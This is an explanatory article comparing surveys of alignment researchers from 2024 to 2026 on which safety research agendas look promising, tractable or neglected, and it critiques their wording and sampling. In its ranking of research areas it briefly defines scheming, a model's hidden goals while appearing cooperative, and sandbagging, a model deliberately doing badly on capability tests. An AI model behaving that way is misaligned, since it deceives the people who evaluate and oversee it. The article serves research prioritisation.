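# Surveys of alignment researchers on promising and neglected research agendas

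## What do these surveys ask, and of whom?

AI alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems, including very capable ones, pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, trace the phrase "AI alignment" to work from around 2016 on the dangers of future, highly advanced systems. Some researchers now examine the internals of trained neural networks to see what they compute, others build tests for dangerous abilities, and a few work on the mathematics of systems that nobody has built. Results alone can't settle which of these efforts will succeed, because many researchers worry most about losing control of very capable systems, and nobody wants to wait for that to happen.

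Funders and newcomers still have to choose among research directions, and since 2024 several groups have asked alignment researchers for guidance. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) wrote *Expert Survey* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They argue that without some ranking of research directions, money and people may follow the most visible laboratories and the prevailing approach, and crowd out less publicised work that would do more good.

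### Research agendas

A research agenda is a line of work with a shared problem, a method and an account of how success would reduce risk. Mechanistic interpretability, for example, addresses the problem that nobody can tell what a neural network is computing just by looking at it. Researchers try to reverse-engineer the network, much as a programmer might reverse-engineer compiled software. They hope auditors could then find signs of deception in a model before its developer releases it.

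The surveys need a list of agendas to ask about, and one such list is the Shallow review, a public index of active technical safety agendas published in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The 2023 edition sorts them into four groups:

- Understanding existing models: researchers test what a trained model can and will do (evaluations) or work out what it computes internally (interpretability).
- Controlling the model: researchers adjust a model's training or its internals so that it behaves as intended, does not deceive people and keeps its intended goals in new situations.
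- Making the AI solve the problem: researchers use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems or to do alignment research.
- Theory work: researchers use mathematics and conceptual analysis to study what an agent is, how a powerful system could stay open to human correction (corrigibility) and which designs would be provably safe.

An index of this kind lists work that somebody is already doing. Arb Research compiled the 2025 edition from public information only, and concedes that it mostly captures problems on which one can already write a paper. So a respondent who rates the categories is rating existing work, and the form doesn't list approaches that nobody pursues. This matters for the best-known survey, which the technology company AE Studio ran in 2024 with the Shallow review's categories, because most of its respondents doubted that current agendas cover the plausible approaches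 well.

O'Brien and colleagues compiled a much more detailed list of 105 research areas in 20 categories. They started from published overviews of large language model safety and revised the list after talking to about 15 experts. It includes cybersecurity for AI models, which many people would not call alignment, and leaves out governance and policy.

### Four questions that sound alike

A survey can ask which agenda will succeed, which matters most, which is neglected, or where the next dollar should go. A researcher can name a different agenda for each question without contradicting herself. Suppose she holds the views in the table below. All the numbers are invented, and a "point" of risk is one percentage point in the probability of a catastrophe.

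| Agenda | People on it now | Chance that it reaches its goal | Cut in risk if it does | Rise in that chance from ten more people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 200 | 80% | 1 point | 0.5 percentage points |
| Interpretability | 150 | 30% | 10 points | 1 percentage point |
| Corrigibility theory | 3 | 2% | 5 points | 1 percentage point |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 30 | 50% | 4 points | 5 percentage points |

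She names evaluations when asked which agenda is most likely to succeed, and interpretability when asked which matters most, since solving it would remove the most risk. She calls corrigibility theory neglected because only three people work on it. But she would assign the next ten people to monitoring, where they would cut risk by 0.2 points (5% of 4), against 0.1 for interpretability, 0.05 for corrigibility theory and 0.005 for evaluations. If the form asks only which agenda is "promising", she has to guess which of these questions the survey's designers meant. She might choose evaluations based on the odds alone, or interpretability after multiplying the odds by the benefit.

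Where to send the next ten people is a marginal question, meaning that it concerns the next unit of money or labour, given what everyone else is already doing. The chance of success and the size of the benefit are absolute, because they describe an agenda as a whole. A researcher can therefore think that one agenda could achieve more and still send the next person to another. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts for the research organisation FAR.AI. The second part of the write-up, *What should AI safety be trying to achieve*, reports that two of them, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, wanted more work on black-box evaluations (tests of a model's outward behaviour) relative to mechanistic interpretability than there was at the time. Cotra thought that evaluations might supply up to 85% of what is needed. Supporters of interpretability hope that breakthroughs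 in it might supply all of it, but she doubted that there was time.

Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most beneficial uses of money and careers, has a standard way to get from absolute judgements to a marginal one. It multiplies three quantities:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved per percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra dollar)

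The three factors are importance (how much solving a problem would help), tractability (how far extra effort would advance it) and neglectedness (how little effort it gets now). Neglectedness is multiplied with the other two because a million dollars doubles the budget of a field that spends one million but adds only 1% to that of a field that spends a hundred million. Neglectedness alone doesn't make an agenda worth pursuing, since an agenda may have only three people on it because everyone else has looked at it and found nothing to do.

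O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents to rate the importance and tractability of research areas on a five-point Likert scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For importance, respondents rated their agreement that solving an area's core challenges and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, they rated their agreement that about $10 million of additional, targeted investment over two years would bring significant and measurable advances. The researchers multiplied each area's mean importance by its mean tractability to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

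Neglectedness has no separate score, but the tractability item partly reflects it. That item specifies a fixed sum of new money, so a respondent who thinks an area already has all the funds it can use should rate it lower. The item is therefore closer to tractability and neglectedness combined than to tractability alone. The fixed sum and the two-year limit also put slow or expensive research at a disadvantage, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Agreement is also an odd measure of importance, because a respondent who is certain that an area would prevent a moderate amount of harm can tick the same box as one who thinks it would prevent nearly all of it.

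Other surveys define their criteria less precisely. AE Studio had respondents rate research directions from "very unpromising" to "very promising", so each had to decide how to weigh the chance of success, the benefit and how many people already work on the direction. McLean asked which research direction or other activity would reduce existential risk the most, which could mean the contribution of all the work on it or the effect of adding more.

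*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) has the most explicit wording about marginal importance. It put a series of statements to readers for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that works on making AI systems compassionate towards all sentient beings. One statement held that work on s-risks, the risks of suffering on an enormous scale, is more important at the margin than work on existential risks. CaML explained in a footnote that this meant "where the next dollar is best spent", not overall importance. It gave no such guidance on the word "neglected" in a statement about non-human suffering. CaML's report on the results, *What is the alignment community thinking*, found that voters had probably judged neglect by different standards. Those who agreed with the statement tended to compare the attention that non-human suffering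 gets with the moral stakes, while those who disagreed tended to compare that attention with what people in general think the subject deserves.

### The surveys from 2024 to 2026

The table shows how each group found its respondents and what it asked them about research priorities. Two of the rows mention LessWrong and the EA Forum, discussion sites where much of the field publishes informally.

| Survey | When | Respondents | Recruitment | Question type |
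|---|---|---|---|---|
| McLean | Interviews March 2023 to February 2024, published May 2024 | 17 | Hand-picked for variety of opinion and background, seniority and ease of contact | Open interview question: which direction will reduce existential risk the most |
| AE Studio | Early 2024 | About 125 | Posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum; $40 to charity per eligible respondent | Five-point ratings of promise; five-point agreement with statements about the field; own view and predicted view of the community; optional free text on what is neglected |
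| O'Brien and colleagues | 21 December 2024 to 4 March 2025 | 53 of 515 invited | Personal invitations, mainly to authors of key papers in each area | Five-point agreement with one statement on importance and one on tractability, per area |
| CaML, panel | 2026, before the open polls | 14 | Named researchers who answered privately | Agreement with 14 statements on an 11-point scale |
| CaML, open polls | From 30 July 2026 | 1,444 votes over 15 polls | Post on the EA Forum, advertised on LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten | Agreement with 15 statements on an 11-point scale |

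The numbers of respondents are not directly comparable. O'Brien and colleagues told people to rate only areas they knew, so their 53 respondents produced 546 assessments, or about five for each of the 105 areas. CaML counts votes, and its open polls drew just under 100 votes each on average. McLean's interviews were loosely structured, so if four people are counted in favour of something, at least four thought it worth bringing up, but the other 13 did not necessarily disagree. The wording of the questions also changed as the interviews went on.

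Unlike the other surveys, AE Studio's asked each respondent to answer the statements about the field twice, once in the form "I think" and once as a guess at what the alignment community believes. It did much the same for the research directions. Readers can therefore compare what researchers think with what they suppose their colleagues think. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* discloses that AE Studio is itself interested in pursuing neglected approaches. The company published the anonymised data, so others can check its interpretation.

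### Who counts as an alignment researcher

Each survey defined the field differently. When AE Studio posted *Survey for alignment researchers!* on LessWrong, a reader asked whether "alignment researchers" included people who had taken an introductory course or were on an alignment training programme. AE Studio replied that anyone associated with alignment was welcome and that the form would record the details. To count towards the charity payment, however, a researcher had to have current grant funding. AE Studio's donation list covers 93 part-time or full-time researchers, compared with roughly 125 people in the sample, though some of the gap may be due to responses that arrived after donations stopped on 9 March. The analysis generally included everyone, and AE Studio found that stricter criteria did not change the key results.

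*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) has a narrower standard for participants. It compares ideas from AI systems with ideas from 28 human researchers, each with at least a year of technical safety experience and a paper on the failure in question. Many newcomers who could take AE Studio's survey would not qualify. O'Brien and colleagues also looked for people through their publications, which favours established authors and areas where papers are easy to produce.

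Hand-picked groups can over-represent some parts of the field and leave out others. Howie Lempel commented on the EA Forum that about five of the 14 members of CaML's panel seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and that nobody would say close to half of core alignment researchers work on non-human wellbeing or astronomical suffering. CaML accepted the point. McLean interviewed nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early centre of theory work, because none of the staff he approached was available, and several of the people he did interview criticised the institute. His interviewees also complained that "the AI safety community" has no clear membership. He usually answered that it meant everyone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe from AI, which did not fully satisfy them.

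These practical choices reflect a disagreement about what "alignment" means. Jha and colleagues distinguish three meanings: AI systems that reliably do the task their users set, systems that do not worsen undesirable trends in society, and systems that do not pursue harmful goals of their own and take over. These can conflict. Making a language model state fewer falsehoods is alignment work in the first sense, but someone who fears a takeover may object to it, unless it comes with specific countermeasures, because it makes a possibly hostile system more competent. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) likewise describes subfields that share terminology but differ in motivation and scope. A survey advertised on LessWrong will mostly reach people who have the third meaning in mind. Academics who improve the reliability of models may never see it, or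 may not think it is meant for them.

Nobody keeps a register of the field, so those who want to study it assemble their own. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of published research, extends an existing collection of AI safety papers with work from 35 laboratories and some individual authors, chosen from references in earlier studies, and then adds papers from other organisations. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* comes closest to a headcount. It estimates that technical AI safety has about 600 full-time equivalents, a unit in which two half-time researchers count as one. Its author searched for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and estimated the staff of each from its website. A reader who does technical safety work at a university objected that this measures employment at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, whereas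 many academics do such work without the label and some staff at the listed organisations do something else. The author agreed, and gave the example of an "LLM researcher" who divides the week between ordinary benchmarking and new alignment methods and is not counted.

Comparing AE Studio's 125 respondents with those 600 does not show that the survey reached a fifth of the field, because the figures come from different years and the 600 are full-time posts, not people. O'Brien and colleagues report that about one in ten of the people they invited took part, but they had selected those people from the literature. Without a list of the whole population, none of these groups could draw a random sample or correct for the kinds of researcher who did not answer.

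## What did the 2024 survey of alignment researchers find?

In early 2024, AE Studio, a software and data-science consultancy that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers about their field. Respondents saw the most promise in evaluations and interpretability and the least in theory work. Few thought the field would solve alignment in time, and they generally doubted that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches. AE Studio concluded that researchers should explore more neglected approaches, which is the kind of work it does itself.

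### How the survey worked

AE Studio announced the survey on LessWrong on 3 February 2024 and published the results that May. It said the form would take 10 to 15 minutes and offered respondents a personal report comparing their results with the field's. One reader timed the form at 30 minutes, including the optional text questions. The $40 donations totaled $3,720. AE Studio also ran a parallel survey of about 250 people active in effective altruism who did not work on alignment.

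Only part of the survey covered research priorities. Respondents first described their careers, then answered questions from standard psychological scales on personality, moral values, self-control and appetite for risk. AE Studio hoped that researchers' psychology would help explain which directions the field overlooks. The questions about alignment came last, including some in which respondents guessed what the community believes.

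The company charted the ratings of research directions by scoring each answer from −2 for "very unpromising" to +2 for "very promising" and adding up the scores. These totals can hide disagreement. For example, if 100 people all called interpretability "somewhat promising", it would get 100 points. Theory work would also get 100 points (150 minus 50) if 75 of them called it "very promising" and the other 25 called it "very unpromising".

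### Which directions looked most promising

Respondents ranked the four groups of the Shallow review in this order: understanding existing models, controlling the model, making the AI solve the problem, and theory work. They also correctly predicted that the community would rank them this way. AE Studio gives "superalignment", OpenAI's plan at the time to have AI systems do alignment research, as the best-known example of making the AI solve the problem.

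Respondents seem to have rated whole groups of agendas rather than individual ones. One item covered controlling the AI and listed deception, model edits, value alignment and goal robustness together in brackets. A respondent who expected a lot from interpretability and little from evaluations would have had to average the two, so the ranking can't show which of them put their group in first place. In the 2023 index, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, that group also includes the science of deep learning, which studies how and why neural networks learn what they do. The theory group is even more mixed. It ranges from complete schemes for building a safe system to research on how agents cooperate, and many researchers would take one of these seriously and dismiss the other.

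Theory came last, but respondents could have called all four groups "very promising", so its rank doesn't mean they thought it useless. AE Studio reports only that they were less excited about theory than about the other three, and warns against concluding that theorists should all take up mechanistic interpretability.

MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers, commented on the results that its applicants and interested mentors for summer 2024 had much the same priorities as the survey's respondents. They too ranked understanding existing models highest and theory work lowest, with the other two groups of agendas in between. This is useful evidence because it includes mentors and doesn't depend on who chose to fill in AE Studio's form. But it isn't fully independent, because the people in both samples come from the same small community. Of the 93 survey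 respondents who chose a charity, 26 chose MATS. Applicants may also name a direction for reasons other than its promise, such as expecting to find a mentor or a job in it.

The word "promising" caused more problems in the parallel survey, where AE Studio found that people active in effective altruism rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than work on risks from AI. A commenter on the EA Forum disputed this, citing a larger survey of the movement in which the most engaged members gave the highest priority to AI risk and biosecurity. The same pattern held among more than 500 people employed by effective altruist organisations. The commenter pointed out that "promising" is hard to interpret because it can suggest something young and undeveloped. A person might call a small cause promising and still want most of the money to go to a large, established one.

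AE Studio replied that the two surveys had asked different questions of different samples, but agreed that the larger survey's questions about resources were a better guide to action. The same limitation applies to the alignment results, because the company used the same kind of rating for them. If "promising" does favour undeveloped ideas, theory work came last despite wording that should have helped it. A question about where to send the next grant might still have produced a different ranking.

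### Is the field on track?

The survey also presented respondents with a series of statements about the field. Several statements mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. "Capabilities" are what AI systems can do, as opposed to how safely they do it.

| Statement | Answers |
|---|---|
| Current alignment research is on track to solve alignment before AGI | Fewer than 10% agreed; the most common answer was "somewhat disagree" |
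| Current agendas cover the plausible approaches well | Respondents generally disagreed |
| AGI will arrive within five years | Most did not expect this |
| Nobody should do alignment research that might also advance capabilities | About 70% disagreed |
| Advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals | About 65% disagreed |
| Alignment should be a more multidisciplinary field | More than 55% agreed |
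| I support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development | More than 60% agreed |

The original write-up charts the answers on whether the field is on track. AE Studio now states on its website that "fewer than one in ten" alignment researchers expect present methods to succeed before AGI arrives, which is at most 12 people in a sample of 125. The percentages on capabilities come from *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post the company published later in 2024.

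Fewer than one in ten respondents agreed that the field was on track. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, another post by the company, reports that most disagreed. The scale also had a neutral option, so a large share of respondents could have been undecided.

The same post concludes that humanity "may well be on track to lose control of our future". Respondents could have rejected the statement without believing this. Some may have thought that people could keep AGI in check by monitoring it closely, without a full solution to alignment, or that governments would slow its development. Asked separately about making significant progress on alignment before AGI, respondents gave answers that AE Studio describes as hopeful, or at least not pessimistic. They could expect significant progress and still doubt that anyone would solve alignment in time.

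Respondents could also disagree that research is on track "before AGI" either because they thought it was moving too slowly or because they expected AGI soon. Most of the sample did not expect AGI before early 2029, so very short timelines can't account for most of the pessimism. These respondents apparently doubted that the field would succeed even with five or more years to work.

AE Studio's website also changes the question slightly. Respondents were judging the course of current alignment research, but the website follows the "one in ten" figure with criticism of methods that developers already use, such as training models on human ratings of their answers and filtering their outputs. A reader could easily think respondents were judging those methods, which much of alignment research aims to replace. A researcher might be sure that training on human ratings will fail with very capable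 systems and still think the field is on track to find something better.

The website states the finding in the present tense, but the answers date from early 2024, and some researchers have since become more optimistic. *No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 news article in Transformer, describes two. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Two people's views don't show what the whole field thinks, and the article's headline contradicts their optimism, but a repeat of the survey might not produce the same figure.

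The answers on coverage are harder to use. AE Studio reports their direction and shows a chart, but gives no percentage in the text. The item also doesn't define "covered". If three people in the world work on corrigibility theory, one respondent may count it as covered and another may not. A respondent who complains about poor coverage may therefore be thinking only of ideas that nobody pursues, or also of agendas that are on the index but short of staff. "Plausible" is just as open to interpretation. A researcher might call an approach plausible if it had a 1% chance of working, and agree that nobody covers it, without wanting to spend a year on it.

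### Are the favourites a local optimum?

AE Studio suspects that alignment research is at a local optimum, a position that is better than the nearby alternatives but not the best overall. On this account, researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because they can make quick, measurable and prestigious progress there, but solving alignment may require different work.

The survey supports part of this. Respondents rated evaluations and interpretability highest but still did not expect the field to succeed, so they can't have thought these two approaches would be enough at the current pace. Their doubts about coverage suggest they saw room for other approaches, and a majority wanted the field to draw on more disciplines.

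But the same answers fit other explanations. A researcher might believe that interpretability is the best agenda there is, but that it needs another fifteen years or ten times as many people. She would rate it "very promising" and disagree that the field is on track, because even the best agenda may not be enough. She would probably want more money for interpretability before anyone funded something new.

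Another possibility is that researchers have looked at the alternatives and found them worse. The survey offers some support for this, since theory work was the least popular alternative on the form. AE Studio relies on the respondents' judgement when they say that the field is off track, but discounts it when they say that theory work is less promising. This can be consistent, because people can often tell that a project is failing without knowing what would work better. But the case for any particular neglected approach then needs support from something other than these ratings.

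AE Studio did not ask respondents why they rated the directions as they did, so its explanation about quick and prestigious results is a guess, and the company presents it as one. The company also measured impatience by asking respondents to choose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. If a taste for quick results drew people to evaluations and interpretability, one would expect impatient respondents to rate theory work lower, but they rated it slightly higher, with a correlation of 0.19. The company suggests that people who discount the future feel less urgency about alignment and so are more open to impractical work. However, the correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the ratings, and it may be a coincidence, since the company looked for many such relationships. Impatience about money may also have little to do with impatience about research.

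AE Studio held its view before it had these data. In an agenda that it published before the survey, AE Studio had already raised the possibility that the dominant research agendas were at "local maxima", and argued for taking many shots on goal. It supported the argument with a simple model. Suppose there are *n* plausible agendas, and researchers have meaningfully explored *k* of them. Suppose also that each unexplored agenda has the same small probability *p* of being crucial to solving alignment, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them is crucial is then:

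1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

With 100 unexplored agendas and a probability of 1% for each, the result is about 63%. With 1,000 it is over 99%.

The survey's coverage item gives some evidence about *n* − *k*, because respondents who see poor coverage presumably think that many plausible agendas remain. But the survey provides no evidence about *p*, on which the conclusion depends heavily. If each agenda has a 0.1% chance instead of 1%, a hundred of them have only about a 10% chance of including a crucial one. The agendas may not be independent either. If AGI arrives too soon for any new approach to mature, they all fail, and adding more does not help. The model also leaves out the resources needed to explore each agenda and what the same people would have achieved on evaluations or interpretability. AE Studio calls the model highly simplified and uses it to explain why the company wants to try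 many approaches at once.

The low rating of theory work may not apply to AE Studio's own approaches. The company thought they would probably all fall into the theory group, but the ten ideas in its earlier agenda include bringing neuroscientists into mechanistic interpretability, training AI systems on signals from people's brains and lobbying governments to fund alignment research. The 2025 Shallow review lists the company's work under *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, describes it as a search for overlooked empirical ideas and classes it as engineering. Respondents probably had little of this in mind when they rated corrigibility and provably safe designs. Their low opinion of theory is therefore weak evidence against AE Studio's approaches, and their doubts about coverage are equally weak evidence in their favor.

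### Who answered

Most respondents were under 30, and men outnumbered women by about nine to one. About 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. Roughly 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more, and the rest had joined since early 2022. Those who named an employer came from 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research, a non-profit alignment laboratory. Google DeepMind is not on the list, but respondents did not have to say where they worked. An organisation needed only one respondent to be listed, so the list does not show how many people the survey reached at each.

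One reader who had started the survey and given up argued that the sample was probably weaker than it looked. The form was long, had compulsory questions that didn't interest this reader, and came from a little-known company that was new to the field. The reader argued that senior people with little spare time would be the most likely to drop out, leaving a more junior group than the term "alignment researchers" suggests. The reader also suspected that many of the "organisation leaders" ran small or informal projects.

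AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year, and that these were the people it had wanted to reach. It also pointed to the list of employers. This answers the criticism that the respondents were mostly hobbyists or students. It doesn't show that senior researchers took part in proportion to their numbers, because someone with a grant and eighteen months' experience can still be junior. AE Studio also doesn't know who saw the survey but didn't complete it.

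The donation may also have attracted people who wanted to support a particular organisation. One respondent wrote on the EA Forum that they had heard about the survey through the Slack workspace of AI Safety Camp, a programme where newcomers work in teams on research projects. The respondent was keen to earn the camp $40 because its funding was in doubt at the time, but wasn't sure they were involved enough to count as an alignment researcher. Of the 93 researchers who directed a donation, 37 chose the camp, more than chose any other organisation.

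AE Studio answered that the camp's public appeal for money could have attracted donations from people with no connection to it, and that only 7 of 124 respondents said they were involved with it. The true number of people who came through the camp is hard to determine, because some of the 37 donors surely had no link to it, while former participants and members of its Slack might not describe themselves as involved. It is also unclear in which direction they would have skewed the results, since a newcomer may be as keen on interpretability as anyone else.

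AE Studio also defends the survey by saying that its key results hold under stricter criteria. The repository *alignment survey dashboard* contains the code for a tool that lets anyone filter the data, but a sample this small can reveal only large differences between groups. If 75% of 124 people have more than a year's experience, the comparison is between about 93 people and 31. On a statement that half of the sample agrees with, the two groups would have to differ by about 20 percentage points for the difference to be significant on a standard test.

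The respondent from AI Safety Camp used the tool and found a gap of about that size. Around 55% of those who had published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with around 75% of those who had not. Another reader objected that the question combines two policies, so someone who supported a slowdown but opposed a full pause would have to give the same answer as someone who supported both. That makes the level of support hard to interpret, but it doesn't explain why published and unpublished researchers differ. The mix of experience in the sample affects the result, at least on this question.

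The company has since described its respondents more generously than these figures justify. In March 2026 its website called them "top alignment researchers", according to a copy in Longterm Wiki's *AE Studio*. *The case for a negative alignment tax* refers to more than a hundred researchers with grant funding, although the 80% of 124 respondents with funding of any kind come to about 99. The company's website also has a version of the original write-up, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), with a caption stating that 125 alignment researchers "don't think their field is poised to solve alignment", as if all of them had agreed.

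Even a badly skewed sample would probably not overturn the finding that few researchers thought the field was on track. If the survey completely missed half of the field, and 40% of that half would have agreed with the statement (four times the share among respondents), only about 25% of the whole field would agree. The ranking of research directions is less robust, because a modest change in who answered could swap two groups with similar totals. The priorities MATS reported make a swap less likely at the top and bottom of the ranking, but they don't settle whether researchers prefer controlling the model to having AI solve the problem.

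## Which areas do specialists rate as both important and tractable?

AE Studio's survey covered only broad groups of agendas. About a year later, O'Brien and colleagues asked specialists to rate the importance and tractability of 105 narrower areas separately. Testing for dangerous capabilities and monitoring AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) scored well on both. Much of computer security looked important but hard to advance quickly, and theory scored low. However, many of the top areas had only three or four raters, all of whom had chosen the field they were rating.

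### How the scores work

Each of the 53 respondents chose one or more of 20 fields that matched their expertise, then rated the three to seven areas in each. Rating a field took about ten minutes, and respondents could skip any area or answer "don't know". About half of the respondents worked at universities.

An area's promise score is its mean importance rating multiplied by its mean tractability rating, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Importance means reducing the risk of severe harm, and tractability means that $10 million over two years would produce measurable advances. An area scores 9 if everyone answers "neutral" to both questions and 16 if everyone answers "agree".

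The ranking covers only 76 areas, because O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 that had fewer than three ratings on either question. These include every area in fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, which are missing because too few specialists rated them, not because specialists rated them poorly. The ranking also omits tests of whether AI systems can automate AI research, although the other three areas in the same field came second, third and fifth.

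| Place | Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which capabilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for persuasion, deception, scheming and situational awareness | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
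| 5 | Tests of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 7 | Measuring how groups of agents behave | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security of multi-agent systems | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| 9 | Estimating cyber threats from advanced AI | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |
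| 11 | Safety of interactions between agents | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) | 17.63 |
| 12 | How language models reason, and the limits of their reasoning | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 |
| 13 | Checking and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| 14 | Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 (14) | 4.20 (15) | 17.40 |
| 15 | Control of untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |

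Scheming means pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. A model with situational awareness may be able to detect that it is being tested. The sixth area includes work on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues say they included only areas with a mean of at least 4 on both questions. Two areas on their published list fall short: the safety of interactions between agents (3.86 for tractability) and the study of how language models reason (3.50). Fifteen areas in the full results pass, but the list omits two of them, communication and transparency between agents (4.00 and 4.25) and designing AI to accommodate several value systems at once (4.00 on both). The list apparently shows the fifteen highest promise scores, without the filter. Research on how models reason made the list only because a perfect score for importance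 offset a middling one for tractability. The general picture stays the same, but a funder looking for work that specialists rate highly on both questions should replace the two areas that fall short with the two that were omitted.

### How much one answer can change

Three people rated the importance of forecasting new capabilities, and all three strongly agreed that it was important. The area ranks first, with a score of 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25. If one of them had answered "agree", the mean would have been 4.67 and the score 19.83, which is third place. A "neutral" instead would have lowered the score to 18.42, which is sixth. Nine people rated the monitoring of AI agents, so each rating affects the score less. If one of them had rated its importance a point lower, its score would have fallen from 19.70 to 19.23 and it would still have ranked fourth.

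The exact order at the top therefore deserves little weight. The best-supported rating is probably the one for detecting hidden capabilities, which placed sixth. Sixteen people rated it, more than any other area, and they agreed more closely than the raters of any other area O'Brien and colleagues list for strong consensus. Many people also rated monitoring and evaluation methods, and they too agreed closely.

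One respondent worried that research on forecasting capabilities, the top-ranked area, would also help developers build more capable systems, which could cancel out the safety benefits. The promise score has no term for harm, so a respondent with this worry has to lower the importance rating or leave the worry out.

The scores also depend on how much each step of the scale counts for. O'Brien and colleagues count the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" as one point, the same as any other step. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked 14 experts to rate the importance of AI security projects from 1 to 5, then converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, because the wording of their scoring guide implied large differences between the upper grades. All three ratings for capability forecasting were 5s. Changing one to a 4 would reduce its mean importance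 from 100 to 70, a fall of 30%, compared with 7% on the original scale.

If the best areas would do ten times as much good as the good ones, a scale with equal steps understates the difference. But with a small panel, the steeper scale makes the result depend heavily on who gives top marks. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that it may amplify extreme ratings. In their example, seven of ten people answer 4 and three answer 5. They disagree only mildly, with a standard deviation of 0.48, but after conversion the standard deviation is 43.5, larger than the mean of 37.

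### Important, but hard to advance in two years

Several areas scored high for importance but much lower for tractability. Most concern the security of AI systems, including protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run the model.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Place by promise | Place by importance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control for model weights | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 | Joint 3 |
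| Supply chain security | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 | Joint 7 |
| Secure storage of weights and keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 | Joint 11 |
| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 | Joint 7 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 39 | Joint 19 |

Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect data and models even during processing. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to output information it holds internally, including information it would otherwise leave out.

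The tractability question largely explains why these areas fall so far. Security work can require new hardware and company-wide changes, and $10 million over two years may not pay for much of it. O'Brien and colleagues chose these limits to find useful near-term grants rather than grand-challenge bets, and they suggest that governments put larger sums into the security areas. If a bigger budget raised the tractability of access control from 2.75 to 4.25, its promise score would rise from 13.06 to 20.19, level with third place. The survey covered only one budget, so whether a bigger one would have this effect is unknown.

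A low rating for tractability can also mean different things. One respondent might answer "disagree" because they think eliciting latent knowledge needs ten years of steady funding, and would therefore want a long grant. Another might give the same answer because they think nobody has an idea worth funding.

The requirement that advances be "measurable" probably favors evaluations as well, because a team can build a new test within two years and show what it detects. A theorist might spend those two years finding that a promising definition of corrigibility doesn't work, which is progress but hard to measure.

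Gekker and colleagues found an even sharper split between importance and ease in AI security. They had one group rate importance and another seven experts rate the effort each project would need, while researchers counted existing projects on the same problem. They then calculated:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for the new project, on the assumption that it will contribute as much as each existing one. Confidential computing came fourth for importance, with 42.73 on the converted scale, but scored only 0.02 for cost-effectiveness. A public hub of security tools and training materials scored 8.75 for importance and had the highest cost-effectiveness score, 2.29. Because the formula divides by the number of competing projects, a popular problem scores much lower even if the existing projects are all too small to solve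 it. The formula is also a weak guide to how much good a cheap project can do in total, and the hub would be a poor substitute for protecting model weights. Auditing protocols for AI companies and a risk management framework for AI agents did well on both measures.

### Where theory and interpretability came

O'Brien and colleagues report that theoretical approaches clustered at the bottom of their ranking. The last three places went to mathematical research on how neural networks learn, such as the study of the "loss landscape" that a training algorithm navigates. Only three people rated each. A different kind of theory work came last in AE Studio's survey. The Shallow review puts the science of deep learning in the same group as evaluations and interpretability, so the areas O'Brien and colleagues ranked lowest belong to the group that was most popular in AE Studio's survey.

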